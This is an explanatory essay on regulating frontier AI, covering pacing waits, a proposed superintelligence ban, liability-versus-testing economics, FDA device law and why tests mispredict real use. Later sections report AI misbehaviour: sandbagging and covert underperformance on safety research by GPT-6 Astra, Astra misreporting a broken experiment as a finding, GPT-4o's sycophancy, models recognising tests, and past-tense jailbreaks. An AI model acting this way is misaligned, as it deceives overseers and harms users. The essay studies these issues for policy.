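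Some evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up its own development. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was a large part of the reason. Kapoor and colleagues are more cautious because, in their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. Both findings could be right, since AI may greatly speed up well-defined work while people still have to choose which questions are worth pursuing.

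Amodei recommends a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic's own wait is only 14 days, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports. The company may lengthen its wait later. During the 14 days, it can still use the new model for safety and security work.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait almost indescribably inadequate. Häggström supposes there might be six more generations of Claude models once recursive self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would add at most 84 days.

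The real delay would be shorter than the waiting period, because a company can keep using its old model while it waits. Suppose researchers work *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one. In a wait of *W* days, they do as much as they could have done in *W*/*s* days with the new model, so they lose *W*(1 − 1/*s*) days. If the new model doubles their speed, they lose seven days in a 14-day wait and 45 in a 90-day wait. If it makes them ten times as fast, they lose about 13 and 81 days. The rule therefore delays research most when a new model is a big improvement, which is also when people most need time to study it.

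But 14 days isn't long enough for much study. OpenAI took 25 days to confirm its suspicion about Astra's cyber capabilities, and outside reviewers spent three months on Google DeepMind's safety case. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants written into law would be much more useful.

#### Who sets the pace

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, to improve security and alignment. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

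In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay on the subject in September, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. Karpf also noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A leading company may benefit from a slowdown that holds its rivals back. The November proposals partly meet this objection because they would give outside testers and evaluators real power over Anthropic too. Anthropic's voluntary steps do not meet it, because the company can abandon them at any time.

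### A ban on superintelligence

The strictest form of early control is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, which would ban anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing the US government.

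The bill would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules and a review process. The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise both the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that some employees of AI companies support the bill but that it is unlikely to pass Congress.

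The definition of superintelligence is a problem. If "a broad range" means a few dozen office tasks, the ban might cover models that are already on sale. Someone would also have to test a system to find out whether it counted as superintelligence, and by then the developer might already have committed a crime. That would give developers a strong reason not to test thoroughly. Narayanan and Kapoor described a milder version of this problem in 2024, writing that a developer that can't prevent a misuse is better off not discovering it. Monitoring by the new agency would help, since developers would not be the only ones checking.

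Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. Sanders and Casar would respond to foreign competition with international agreements and export controls. Their ban would be much easier to defend if China agreed to something similar.

### Controlling a model that doesn't exist yet

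Early controls could burden much research that never reaches the public. A company might run hundreds of small training experiments for each model it releases, and it would get little done if each one needed approval. The EU AI Act exempts most research before release. Amodei's plan reduces the burden by covering only new frontier models, so a university group that retrains a small model wouldn't be affected.

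Safety research is a harder case. The Centre for Future Generations points out that developers may deliberately build dangerous models to improve their safety methods, much as some virologists make viruses more dangerous to study them. A ban on dangerous models would need an exception for this work, and somebody would have to check that companies weren't abusing it.

It is also hard to know how dangerous a model will be before training it. METR suggests forecasting, for example with scaling laws, which describe how performance has improved as developers used more computing power. Scaling laws can predict a future model's average test scores reasonably well, but they are less reliable for predicting whether it will be able to break into a well-defended computer. This makes it hard to decide how much evidence a regulator should need to forbid training, since such a danger could rarely be proved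 in advance but could be suspected of almost any model.

A better approach is to judge whether the company is ready for a stronger model. A regulator doesn't need to know exactly what the next model will do to check whether the company could prevent theft, notice misuse by employees and stop an agent that left its test environment. Anthropic applied a similar idea when it postponed pretraining, and it says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Once training starts, a company can test unfinished versions and stop if the model's abilities exceed what the safeguards can handle.

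### What would justify relief

Supporters of sector rules think the best reason to relax a control is a good record in the same use. A chatbot's safe record with prescriptions would not justify letting the same model give legal advice. A test before release would count to the extent that it resembled the use in question.

People who would rely only on lawsuits have few other rules to relax. They can let a company offer a jury its test results as evidence of care, as California's law does. But they have a strong reason to reject immunity, which would remove the only control they want to keep.

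METR and others who worry about what happens inside companies think a good release test is not enough, because it reveals little about theft or internal misuse. They could reasonably accept lighter duties for a developer whose models are far behind the frontier, or a shorter wait for one whose embedded evaluators were satisfied with its security and monitoring. Amodei would not extend this relief to lawsuits, writing that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability." Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this passage with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei also thinks states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

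Under Sanders and Casar's bill, developers of advanced AI other than superintelligence could resume work once the new agency's rules were in place, and could deploy a system if the government approved it. No test result would exempt superintelligence. If a system did well enough on tests of general ability, the government would have it destroyed.

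## Whether testing and oversight can replace each other

A law that protects a company from lawsuits because its product passed a test treats testing and later oversight as substitutes, meaning that more of one reduces the need for the other. But they could also be complements, with each making the other more effective. Economists have studied a version of this question since the 1980s, mostly by comparing safety rules that apply before an accident with lawsuits that follow one.

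### Why rules and lawsuits fail differently

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, named four things that determine whether liability or regulation works better: whether the government or the company knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm it caused, whether its victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

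For a prescription chatbot, some considerations favor lawsuits and others favor rules. The company usually knows its software and its patients better than a regulator does. That favors lawsuits, because a company that expects to pay for accidents can use what it knows to choose its own precautions. But rules work better when a company can't pay for all the harm it causes. A startup with $2 million in the bank can lose only $2 million, even if it injures enough patients to owe $50 million. Rules also work better when patients never learn that software caused their illness, because those patients won't sue.

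*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) formalizes part of this argument. In the model, the regulator doesn't know enough to set the right level of care, and lawsuits give companies too little reason to be careful because some are never sued or can't pay in full. Neither regulation nor liability is always better than the other, and using both is generally better than using one.

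A small example shows why. Suppose two companies run chatbots that renew prescriptions. The small company's patients are mostly young and healthy, while many of the large company's patients take several drugs at once. The companies know this but the regulator doesn't, so it has to set the same requirement for both. Basic testing costs $1 million and thorough testing costs $3 million. The expected harm to patients depends on the testing:

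| | No testing | Basic testing | Thorough testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small company | $4 million | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| Large company | $20 million | $10 million | $3 million |

The total cost of testing and harm is lowest with basic testing at the small company ($2 million) and thorough testing at the large one ($6 million).

Now suppose the small company has so little money that it would pay for only a tenth of the harm it caused. The large company would pay for half, because many of its victims wouldn't sue. With lawsuits alone, the small company does no testing, since it expects to pay only $0.4 million in damages. The large company tests thoroughly, because that costs it $4.5 million including damages, compared with $6 million for basic testing.

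| Policy | Small company | Large company | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits only | No testing, $4 million | Thorough testing, $6 million | $10 million |
| Basic testing required, no lawsuits | $2 million | $11 million | $13 million |
| Thorough testing required, no lawsuits | $3.5 million | $6 million | $9.5 million |
| Basic testing required, and lawsuits | $2 million | Thorough testing by choice, $6 million | $8 million |

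When testing is required and companies can also be sued, the requirement makes small companies test, and the threat of lawsuits makes large companies do more than the minimum.

The regulator should require thorough testing if nobody can sue, but only basic testing if people can. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reached a similar conclusion in a different way. They studied negligence, where a company pays only if a court finds it was careless. They showed that uncertainty makes negligence suits inefficient on their own, and that adding a safety standard can correct this. This standard should be lower than it would be without lawsuits. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment with the same title, completed the argument by adding an assumption they considered mild.

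Money also can't fully compensate someone who dies or is seriously injured. According to *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, this is another reason negligence suits alone can fall short and the best policy may combine them with safety standards.

In these models, testing and lawsuits are partial substitutes, since having one allows the other to be lighter. But that is a poor argument for immunity from lawsuits. If a legislature requires only basic testing because it also relies on lawsuits, and later bars lawsuits against companies that pass, the total cost in the example rises from $8 million to $13 million. That is worse than having lawsuits and no required testing. A legislature that wants to grant immunity should require a much harder test in return.

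Using both isn't always worthwhile. Courts and regulators cost money, and if lawsuits added more than $1.5 million in legal expenses, thorough testing alone would be the cheapest policy in the example. A regulator that knew each company's patients could also set a separate requirement for each company and get the best result without lawsuits. Supporters of certification could argue that an expert assessor who works closely with a company knows nearly as much as that regulator would. That's plausible on the day of the assessment, but the assessor's knowledge goes out of date when the company changes its software or its patients change.

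### A model of testing for AI

Shavell assumes that companies know how dangerous they are and the regulator doesn't. But even the developer of a new AI system may not know how dangerous it is. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) model this problem in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*.

In the model, one company decides how novel an AI to build. A more novel AI is more useful, but the harm it might do is more uncertain. The company can release it to everyone immediately, or try it on a small group of users before deciding. This trial is much closer to a staged release than to a benchmark, because it involves real users.

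Let *B* be the total benefit of the AI, all of which the company collects through its price, and let *H* be the harm to each of *N* households. The company also suffers *H*, so the total harm is (*N* + 1)*H*. Society gains from a release only if *B* exceeds (*N* + 1)*H*, but the company gains whenever *B* exceeds *H*. If an AI is worth $50 million and costs each of a million households $100, it does about $100 million of harm. The company still releases it, because it bears only $100 of that harm.

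Requiring a trial doesn't solve this problem. The trial reveals the $100 harm, but the company still has no reason to act on it.

A regulator could refuse to approve the AI after a bad trial. This helps, but Guerreiro and colleagues show that it still falls short of the best outcome, because the company chooses the design. Suppose one design produces $50 million in benefits and $40 million in harm, while a less novel one produces $45 million in benefits and $5 million in harm. Both would pass, since each does more good than harm. The second is better for society by $30 million, but the company builds the first because it earns $5 million more from it.

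Liability changes how a company designs its system. If the company has to pay for all the harm its system causes other people, its profit equals society's net gain, so it makes the right decisions about design, trials and release without a regulator.

That result no longer holds if the company can't lose more than its revenue. Suppose an untested AI worth $50 million has a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of doing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, so nobody should release it untested. But the company would lose at most its $50 million in revenue, so it expects to pay only $5 million and releases the AI. If the company has to run a trial first, it learns whether the AI is harmful. If the AI is harmful, the company expects to lose all its revenue, so it has no reason to release it.

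Requiring a trial therefore prevents the gamble, and even limited liability then makes the company act on what it learns. Guerreiro and colleagues find that when trials are cheap, this combination comes close to the best possible outcome without requiring the company to get anyone's approval to release. The main drawback is that some AI systems go through unnecessary trials.

In the model, trials can also make a more novel design worthwhile, because people can abandon it if it turns out badly. In one numerical example, the best design with a trial was about 18 times as novel, on the model's scale, as the one an unregulated company would have built.

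### Which assumptions matter

The conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumption that a trial reveals the harm perfectly, even if very few people take part. If the trial missed a rare but terrible failure, the company would release the AI and could again lose no more than its revenue. The model also assumes that a company can undo a release, which it can't do once it has published the AI's parameters, and that a court can measure the harm and trace it to the right company.

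Everyone in the model also agrees about the odds. A revised version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) drops this assumption and reaches a different conclusion. In this version, developers are more optimistic than the rest of society, and the regulator can't observe exactly what they believe. A trial may also produce no information, and even a successful one leaves some uncertainty.

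Liability works badly when a developer is too optimistic, even if it can pay in full. Suppose a developer would earn $50 million by releasing an AI. Society thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI will do $1 billion of harm, which makes the expected harm $100 million, but the developer thinks the chance is 1%. The developer therefore expects to pay only $10 million and releases the AI. The regulator could try to correct for this with a tax, but it would need to know what the developer believed, and developers would pretend to be more worried than they were to get a lower tax.

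In the 2026 version, the best policy is for the regulator to decide whether the AI needs a limited trial, then use the results to allow a wider release or withdraw the AI. This policy achieves the model's best outcome without any liability.

This result is compatible with the earlier finding that approval isn't enough, because the new model starts with an AI that the developer has already designed. The earlier objection to approval was that companies would choose designs that were too risky, and the new model leaves that choice out. It therefore doesn't show that approval makes lawsuits unnecessary for a company that is still deciding what to build.

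The new model also measures welfare by society's beliefs, so the regulator is right by assumption whenever it disagrees with an optimistic developer. If the developer were right, the required trial would only delay a good product. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, both mostly agree about the risk, and courts can enforce damages. They favor trials and approval when disagreement is large, companies can't pay damages, or harm is hard to trace.

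Other models differ on how fast to release AI. As Guerreiro and colleagues describe them, delay is better in a 2024 model by Acemoglu and Lensman, because people learn about the danger of a disaster by waiting. In another 2024 model, by Gans, faster adoption can be better, because people learn about the harms by using AI and can reverse course. Which model is more realistic probably depends on the danger. Waiting won't reveal how often a prescription chatbot confuses two drugs, but it might give researchers time to work out how to contain an AI system that can break into computers.

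Neither version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* supports immunity for a company whose product has passed a laboratory test. In the first, the company is still liable after the trial. In the second, the regulator decides whether to allow the wider release after seeing how the AI affected real users.

### Approved devices and approved drugs

American medical law has tried protecting manufacturers from lawsuits in exchange for review of their products before sale. The Supreme Court reached opposite results for devices and drugs in two cases a year apart.

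*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a Medtronic balloon catheter that burst when a doctor, using it to open Charles Riegel's coronary artery, inflated it beyond its rated pressure. Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, its most demanding review for devices. Riegel and his wife argued that the design and label were defective under New York law, and the Supreme Court ruled against them by 8 to 1.

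*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) arose after a clinician injected Diana Levine with Phenergan, a drug for nausea. The drug entered an artery, and Levine lost much of an arm to gangrene. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but a Vermont jury found that the label should have carried a stronger warning about that method of injection. Wyeth, the drug's maker, asked the Supreme Court to overturn the verdict, but the Court upheld it, 6 to 3.

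The difference between drugs and devices comes mainly from the statutes. A 1976 law on medical devices prohibits states from imposing safety requirements that differ from or add to federal ones, and the Court decided that a state's ordinary negligence rules count as such requirements. Congress never passed a similar provision for prescription drugs. The quality of the review doesn't explain the difference, because the FDA reviews drugs at least as carefully as devices.

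Wyeth had to argue instead that it couldn't obey both the FDA and the jury. The Court disagreed, because FDA rules let a drug company strengthen a warning before the FDA approves the change. A company could win on this ground only with clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning.

The two opinions also differ on whether lawsuits improve safety. In *Riegel*, the majority worried that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped, and so may demand a design that is worse overall. In *Wyeth*, the majority pointed out that drug companies know more about their products than the FDA does, especially once the products are on sale, and that lawsuits can uncover dangers the agency missed. Both arguments are good, because a jury is poorly placed to redesign a catheter but can reasonably ask whether a company ignored reports that its product was hurting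 people.

#### What device makers still have to do

Approved devices remained under FDA oversight after *Riegel*. A manufacturer still needs the agency's permission for design changes that affect safety, and has to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. The agency can also withdraw its approval. The FDA's approval letter for SimpleScreen CRC, a colorectal cancer test, requires annual reports that include how many devices the company has sold. The agency needs that number to work out how common a problem is, since 50 complaints would be a much higher rate for 1,000 devices than for a million.

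Patients can also still sue a manufacturer that broke the FDA's rules, if state law imposes a matching duty. If the chatbot in the warfarin case had premarket approval, the patient couldn't argue that the approved design was careless. But the patient might win by showing that the faulty update changed that design without the required permission. It would be harder to win by showing that the company failed to deal with the pharmacists' complaints. Courts disagree, for example, about whether patients can sue over a failure to report problems to the FDA.

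Most AI devices don't get this protection, because they reach the market through an easier route called 510(k) clearance. The company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed lawsuits over a device cleared this way, because the review mainly assessed equivalence, not safety. The Court noted that a 510(k) review took an average of 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through the 510(k) route in 2025.

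Giving more protection from lawsuits after a deeper review makes some sense. Premarket approval resembles the policy of thorough testing without lawsuits in the example above, but it should work better because the FDA examines each device separately and so knows more than the regulator in the example. An AI certificate based on a few days of testing would be a much weaker reason to block a lawsuit.

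The protection's effect on patients is hard to measure. Several federal appeals courts had blocked similar lawsuits before 2008, so comparing injuries before and after *Riegel* would show only part of the effect. Comparing approved devices with cleared ones is also difficult, because the approved ones include the riskiest devices, such as heart valves. The decisions are therefore better evidence of how such a trade works in law than of whether it makes people safer.

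### Less testing in return for more monitoring

A recent dispute over radiology software was about whether monitoring after release could replace review before it. In October 2025, Harrison.ai, which makes AI for reading medical images, asked the FDA to excuse some products from 510(k) review if their makers did more monitoring after release.

The notice in the Federal Register (2025) covers four types of software that find or diagnose possible disease in medical images, or prioritize scans for radiologists to read. A company would qualify if it already had clearance for a product of the same type or, in some cases, a related one. It would also need a robust monitoring plan and measures on transparency and user training. Other device rules would still apply.

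Under the law, the exemption would have taken effect automatically if the FDA had not responded within 180 days. The agency refused the exemption on April 1, 2026, about three weeks before that deadline.

Harrison.ai had a serious argument that reviewing each new AI ability separately makes patients wait longer for it. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 American radiologists by 2033 and says that AI assists with only about 1% of the country's diagnostic radiology tasks. A hospital with no radiologist on duty at night might benefit from software that checks a chest X-ray for more than 100 problems, even if the software makes some mistakes.

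The petition assumed that a company that had cleared one product could be trusted with the next. The FDA replied that a company might not use the same methods again, and that methods suited to one product might not suit another. It also had some evidence from one product code, where over several years it had put a hold on every submission it eventually cleared, each time partly because of problems with performance testing or its results. Many of the companies that made those submissions already had a clearance for similar software.

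This statistic undermines the petition's main assumption, because experience with one clearance evidently didn't teach companies to submit adequate evidence for the next. Harrison.ai thinks it shows that the FDA's demands need another look. That may be partly right, since a hold shows only that the agency wanted better evidence, and the software may have been good. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) also objected that the exemption would cover entirely new products as well as small changes to old ones.

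#### What monitoring would have missed

Monitoring can replace a test only if people notice the errors in time. The petition claimed that radiologists, by looking at the images or through routine testing, would readily detect changes that made the software less safe. The FDA disagreed, using mammograms as an example. If the software marks a spot as suspicious, the radiologist often can't tell whether the software is right without a biopsy. By the time anyone could identify the mistake, a healthy patient would already have had the procedure. A missed cancer might take even longer to discover.

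The petition also argued that there had been few reports of harm from this kind of software. According to *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices* (Aguilar, 2026), the agency replied that false positives can put patients at risk but nobody records them as adverse events, and that its review before release "may play a role in reducing the number of recalls or adverse events".

The second answer is especially relevant to exemptions. If a review keeps bad products off the market, the products that remain will have a good safety record, and that record can make the review look unnecessary. Conversely, a certified chatbot might have a good record partly because its maker fears lawsuits, so the record wouldn't show that the certificate would be enough without that threat.

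An earlier federal plan to lift reviews of some AI software had a similar weakness. It relied on the FDA's adverse event database, according to AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software*.

The FDA's other main objection was that each company would have judged its own risks and decided what monitoring they required, and the petition gave the agency no way to evaluate the individual plans. The American College of Radiology wanted to fix part of this by attaching conditions to any exemption. AuntMinnie's *ACR sends FDA a wish list for AI device 510(k) exemption petition* describes these conditions, including narrower eligibility, compulsory participation in independent registries that track AI performance, and more direct access for the FDA to information about exempted devices. They would have made the exemption much safer, but radiologists would still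 have been unable to recognize many errors before patients were affected.

#### Using one to speed up the other

The FDA suggested that companies use predetermined change control plans. In such a plan, a company describes future updates and how it will test them. Once the agency approves the plan, the company can make those updates without a new submission each time. The plans are a good solution for planned improvements, but Harrison.ai says they don't solve its main problem, which is how much evidence the FDA demands for software that looks for many conditions at once.

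Harrison.ai now supports several changes to the evidence rules, including one that would let the FDA accept more data from patients in other countries. That change is a better idea than the original petition. If a product has analyzed a million chest X-rays in Britain and Australia, and somebody has checked a good sample of its results against later diagnoses, the FDA could learn things that a small study before release would miss. It would still have to check that American patients and scanners were similar enough, but monitoring in one country could then shorten testing in another. The FDA would still review the product before American hospitals used it.

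## Whether test results predict behavior in use

Whether passing a test justifies lighter legal obligations depends on how well the test predicts behavior in use. Bengio and colleagues report that tests of general-purpose AI often fail to predict it. They call the difference between test results and real behavior the "evaluation gap" and give three main reasons for it.

One reason test results may not predict behavior in use is that many benchmarks don't measure the ability they claim to measure. A model can sometimes get multiple-choice questions right by exploiting patterns in the answers, so its score overstates what it knows. Scores can also be too low, because models in some experiments have done worse on tests than they could have, which researchers call sandbagging.

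A model's test score may also be a poor predictor of how it treats users. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers retrained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same. A hospital that chose between the original and warmer versions by benchmark score would have seen no reason to avoid the more error-prone one.

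Testers also can't anticipate everything users will do. Putting a harmful request in the past tense, for example, was enough to get around some models' safety training.

Benchmarks can still be useful. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that because nobody can test a system on every possible input, a sample has to stand in for the rest, and that this works if the sample is representative. The way to check is to compare test results with how the system later behaved in use.

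### Patients with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues made this comparison for medical advice in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

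The researchers first gave the scenarios directly to three language models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. They then recruited 1,298 people in Britain to imagine being the patient. They randomly assigned each person to one of the models or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right response 56.3% of the time, while their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

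In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. Partly for this reason, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Users named one in their own answers about half as often. Only a third of the conditions the models suggested were correct, so users had to pick out the correct ones without medical training.

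The models were also inconsistent. Two users described symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these failures. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same topics had almost no correlation with how well people did when using the models. AI-simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results correlated only weakly with the participants' results. This is a good reason to be cautious about tests in which one AI interviews another.

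The study is limited because its participants were acting out scenarios and weren't ill, and because much better models have come out since. A newer chatbot might ask more questions and explain its advice more clearly. AMIE's 90% in Boston measures how often the system listed the final diagnosis, not what patients would have concluded or done on their own. The closest comparison in the British study is therefore the 66% to 73% of conversations in which a model mentioned a relevant condition, rather than the users' own much lower results.

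### Two models with nearly the same score

Overall scores can also hide differences that matter for a particular job. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra was ahead in mathematics but behind in software engineering, 164 to 167.

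Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested these models on five kinds of work that Epoch's employees do, such as designing graphics and planning research. They graded the models by the standards they apply to people, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. Both models averaged 65%, so in this case the small gap on the index was a good guide to how the models would compare on this work.

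A month later, the index was a poor guide to performance on real work. In Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the successors of those two models again roughly tied on the index, but on Epoch's work GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. None of the six models in the study met Epoch's standard for employees on any task.

In the October tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them such short responses that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Benchmarks miss such problems because their questions usually come with a sound setup and an answer that is easy to grade, so they don't test whether a model can notice that its own experiment is broken.

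The 17-point gap doesn't prove that Fable 5.2 is better at work in general, because Epoch used a small set of its own tasks and other employers need different things. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, though they considered it bad at software engineering. A law that gave credit for an overall score would treat the two models alike, even for a job at which one was clearly worse.

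### An early warning from hospitals

Epic's sepsis tool, one of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples, had a similar problem before language models became common. It calculated patients' risk of sepsis from their medical records, and hundreds of American hospitals used it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested Epic's tool on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system. When they compared a patient who developed sepsis with one who did not, the tool had given the first patient the higher risk score 63% of the time. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

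At an alert level within the range Epic recommends, its sepsis tool flagged 18% of hospital stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis, so staff would have had to check many patients who didn't have it.

Timing may explain part of the gap. When Wong and colleagues also counted risk scores from up to three hours after sepsis began, their result rose to 80%, close to Epic's own figures. A tool that recognizes sepsis after doctors have started treating it can do well on such a test but be of little use as a warning.

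Epic disputed the findings. In 2022, the medical news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the tool, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and started advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. This was sensible because hospitals differ in their patients and how they keep records. But an independent team had to uncover the problem after the tool was in wide use.

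### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI misjudged an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, even after testing it with real users. The company explained what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations and in an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but they did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update with good scores, and it released the update on April 25.

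Users soon found that ChatGPT was praising bad ideas. According to OpenAI, it also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. One user posted a ChatGPT reply that praised them for stopping their medication. On April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI thinks the problem arose partly because it had started training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The A/B test had much the same weakness, because a trial with users reliably predicts only what it measures, and people may enjoy flattery in a short conversation even if it leads them to a bad decision a week later.

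The expert testers' doubts predicted the model's behavior in use better than the metrics did. OpenAI later said it would let such concerns block a release even when the metrics looked good. A certificate that depended only on passing scores would give a company little reason to delay a release over testers' doubts.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently in a test because it recognizes that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Tests often have telltale features, such as an invented company or an unusually easy chance to misbehave, and a model can learn to recognize them from its training.

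Older technology has had the same problem. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and fully turn on their pollution controls only during those tests. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the scandal as evidence that companies can engineer good test results. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but a language model could learn to behave better in tests without anyone intending it.

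Anthropic's system cards contain some of the best evidence. According to the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the model said it might be in a test in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognizing tests, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) reports that Apollo Research found nothing egregious in its early tests of the model, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo doubted the results were strong evidence either way. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment, because better experiments would have taken too long.

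These counts include only the cases in which a model wrote down its suspicion, and a model might recognize other tests without saying so. This makes it harder to interpret one of GPT-6 Astra's best results, its clean record in the test based on the Hugging Face accident. That record may reflect a real improvement, but if Astra recognized the test, the result would be weaker evidence of how it behaves in use.

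Passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if models that misbehave can recognize the test. Suppose 10% of models are bad, meaning they have a serious tendency to misbehave, and these pass the test 20% of the time, while the others pass 95% of the time. After a pass, the chance that a model is bad falls from 10% to 2.3%. But if bad models often recognize the test and pass 80% of the time, the chance falls only to 8.6%. The certificate would look the same in both cases. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) makes the related point that regulators may approve a system because of a score that has become a much less precise measure of what the system can do.

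OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so.

### Where tests have forecast well

Tests have also made good forecasts, including for AI systems whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

Lauritzen and colleagues (2022) tested mammogram-reading software on 114,421 past breast screenings in Denmark. They estimated that it could reduce radiologists' reading by 62.6% and false alarms by about a quarter, while finding about as many cancers. In their later study of clinics in the Copenhagen area, reading fell by 33.5% and false alarms by about a third after the clinics started using the software, and the share of screened women with a detected cancer rose from 0.70% to 0.82%.

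The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the main effects but overestimated how much work the software would save, largely because it assumed that no radiologist would read the scans the software classified as normal. In the clinics, one radiologist still did. The later study compared two periods, so other changes between them may also have affected its results. Even so, this is strong evidence that tests on past cases can be useful when the cases come from the same region and researchers know which patients turned out to have cancer.

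Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has reported good results both in simulated tests and on public roads. In 2021, its researchers tested its software in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it. Another Waymo team, led by Kusano, later examined 7.14 million miles that the company's cars had driven on public roads with no human driver. The rate of crashes with reported injuries was about 80% lower than the team's estimate for human drivers.

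*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that a raw count of crashes is a poor measure of safety, since a company whose cars drive more miles will usually have more crashes. Even a rate per mile can mislead if one group drives on easier roads or reports minor crashes less often. Kusano's team had good mileage data and tried to match the conditions, but its conclusion applies only to the kinds of roads and conditions it studied. The Waymo results are good evidence that the earlier simulations were right about the direction of the effect, but not that they could predict an exact crash rate.

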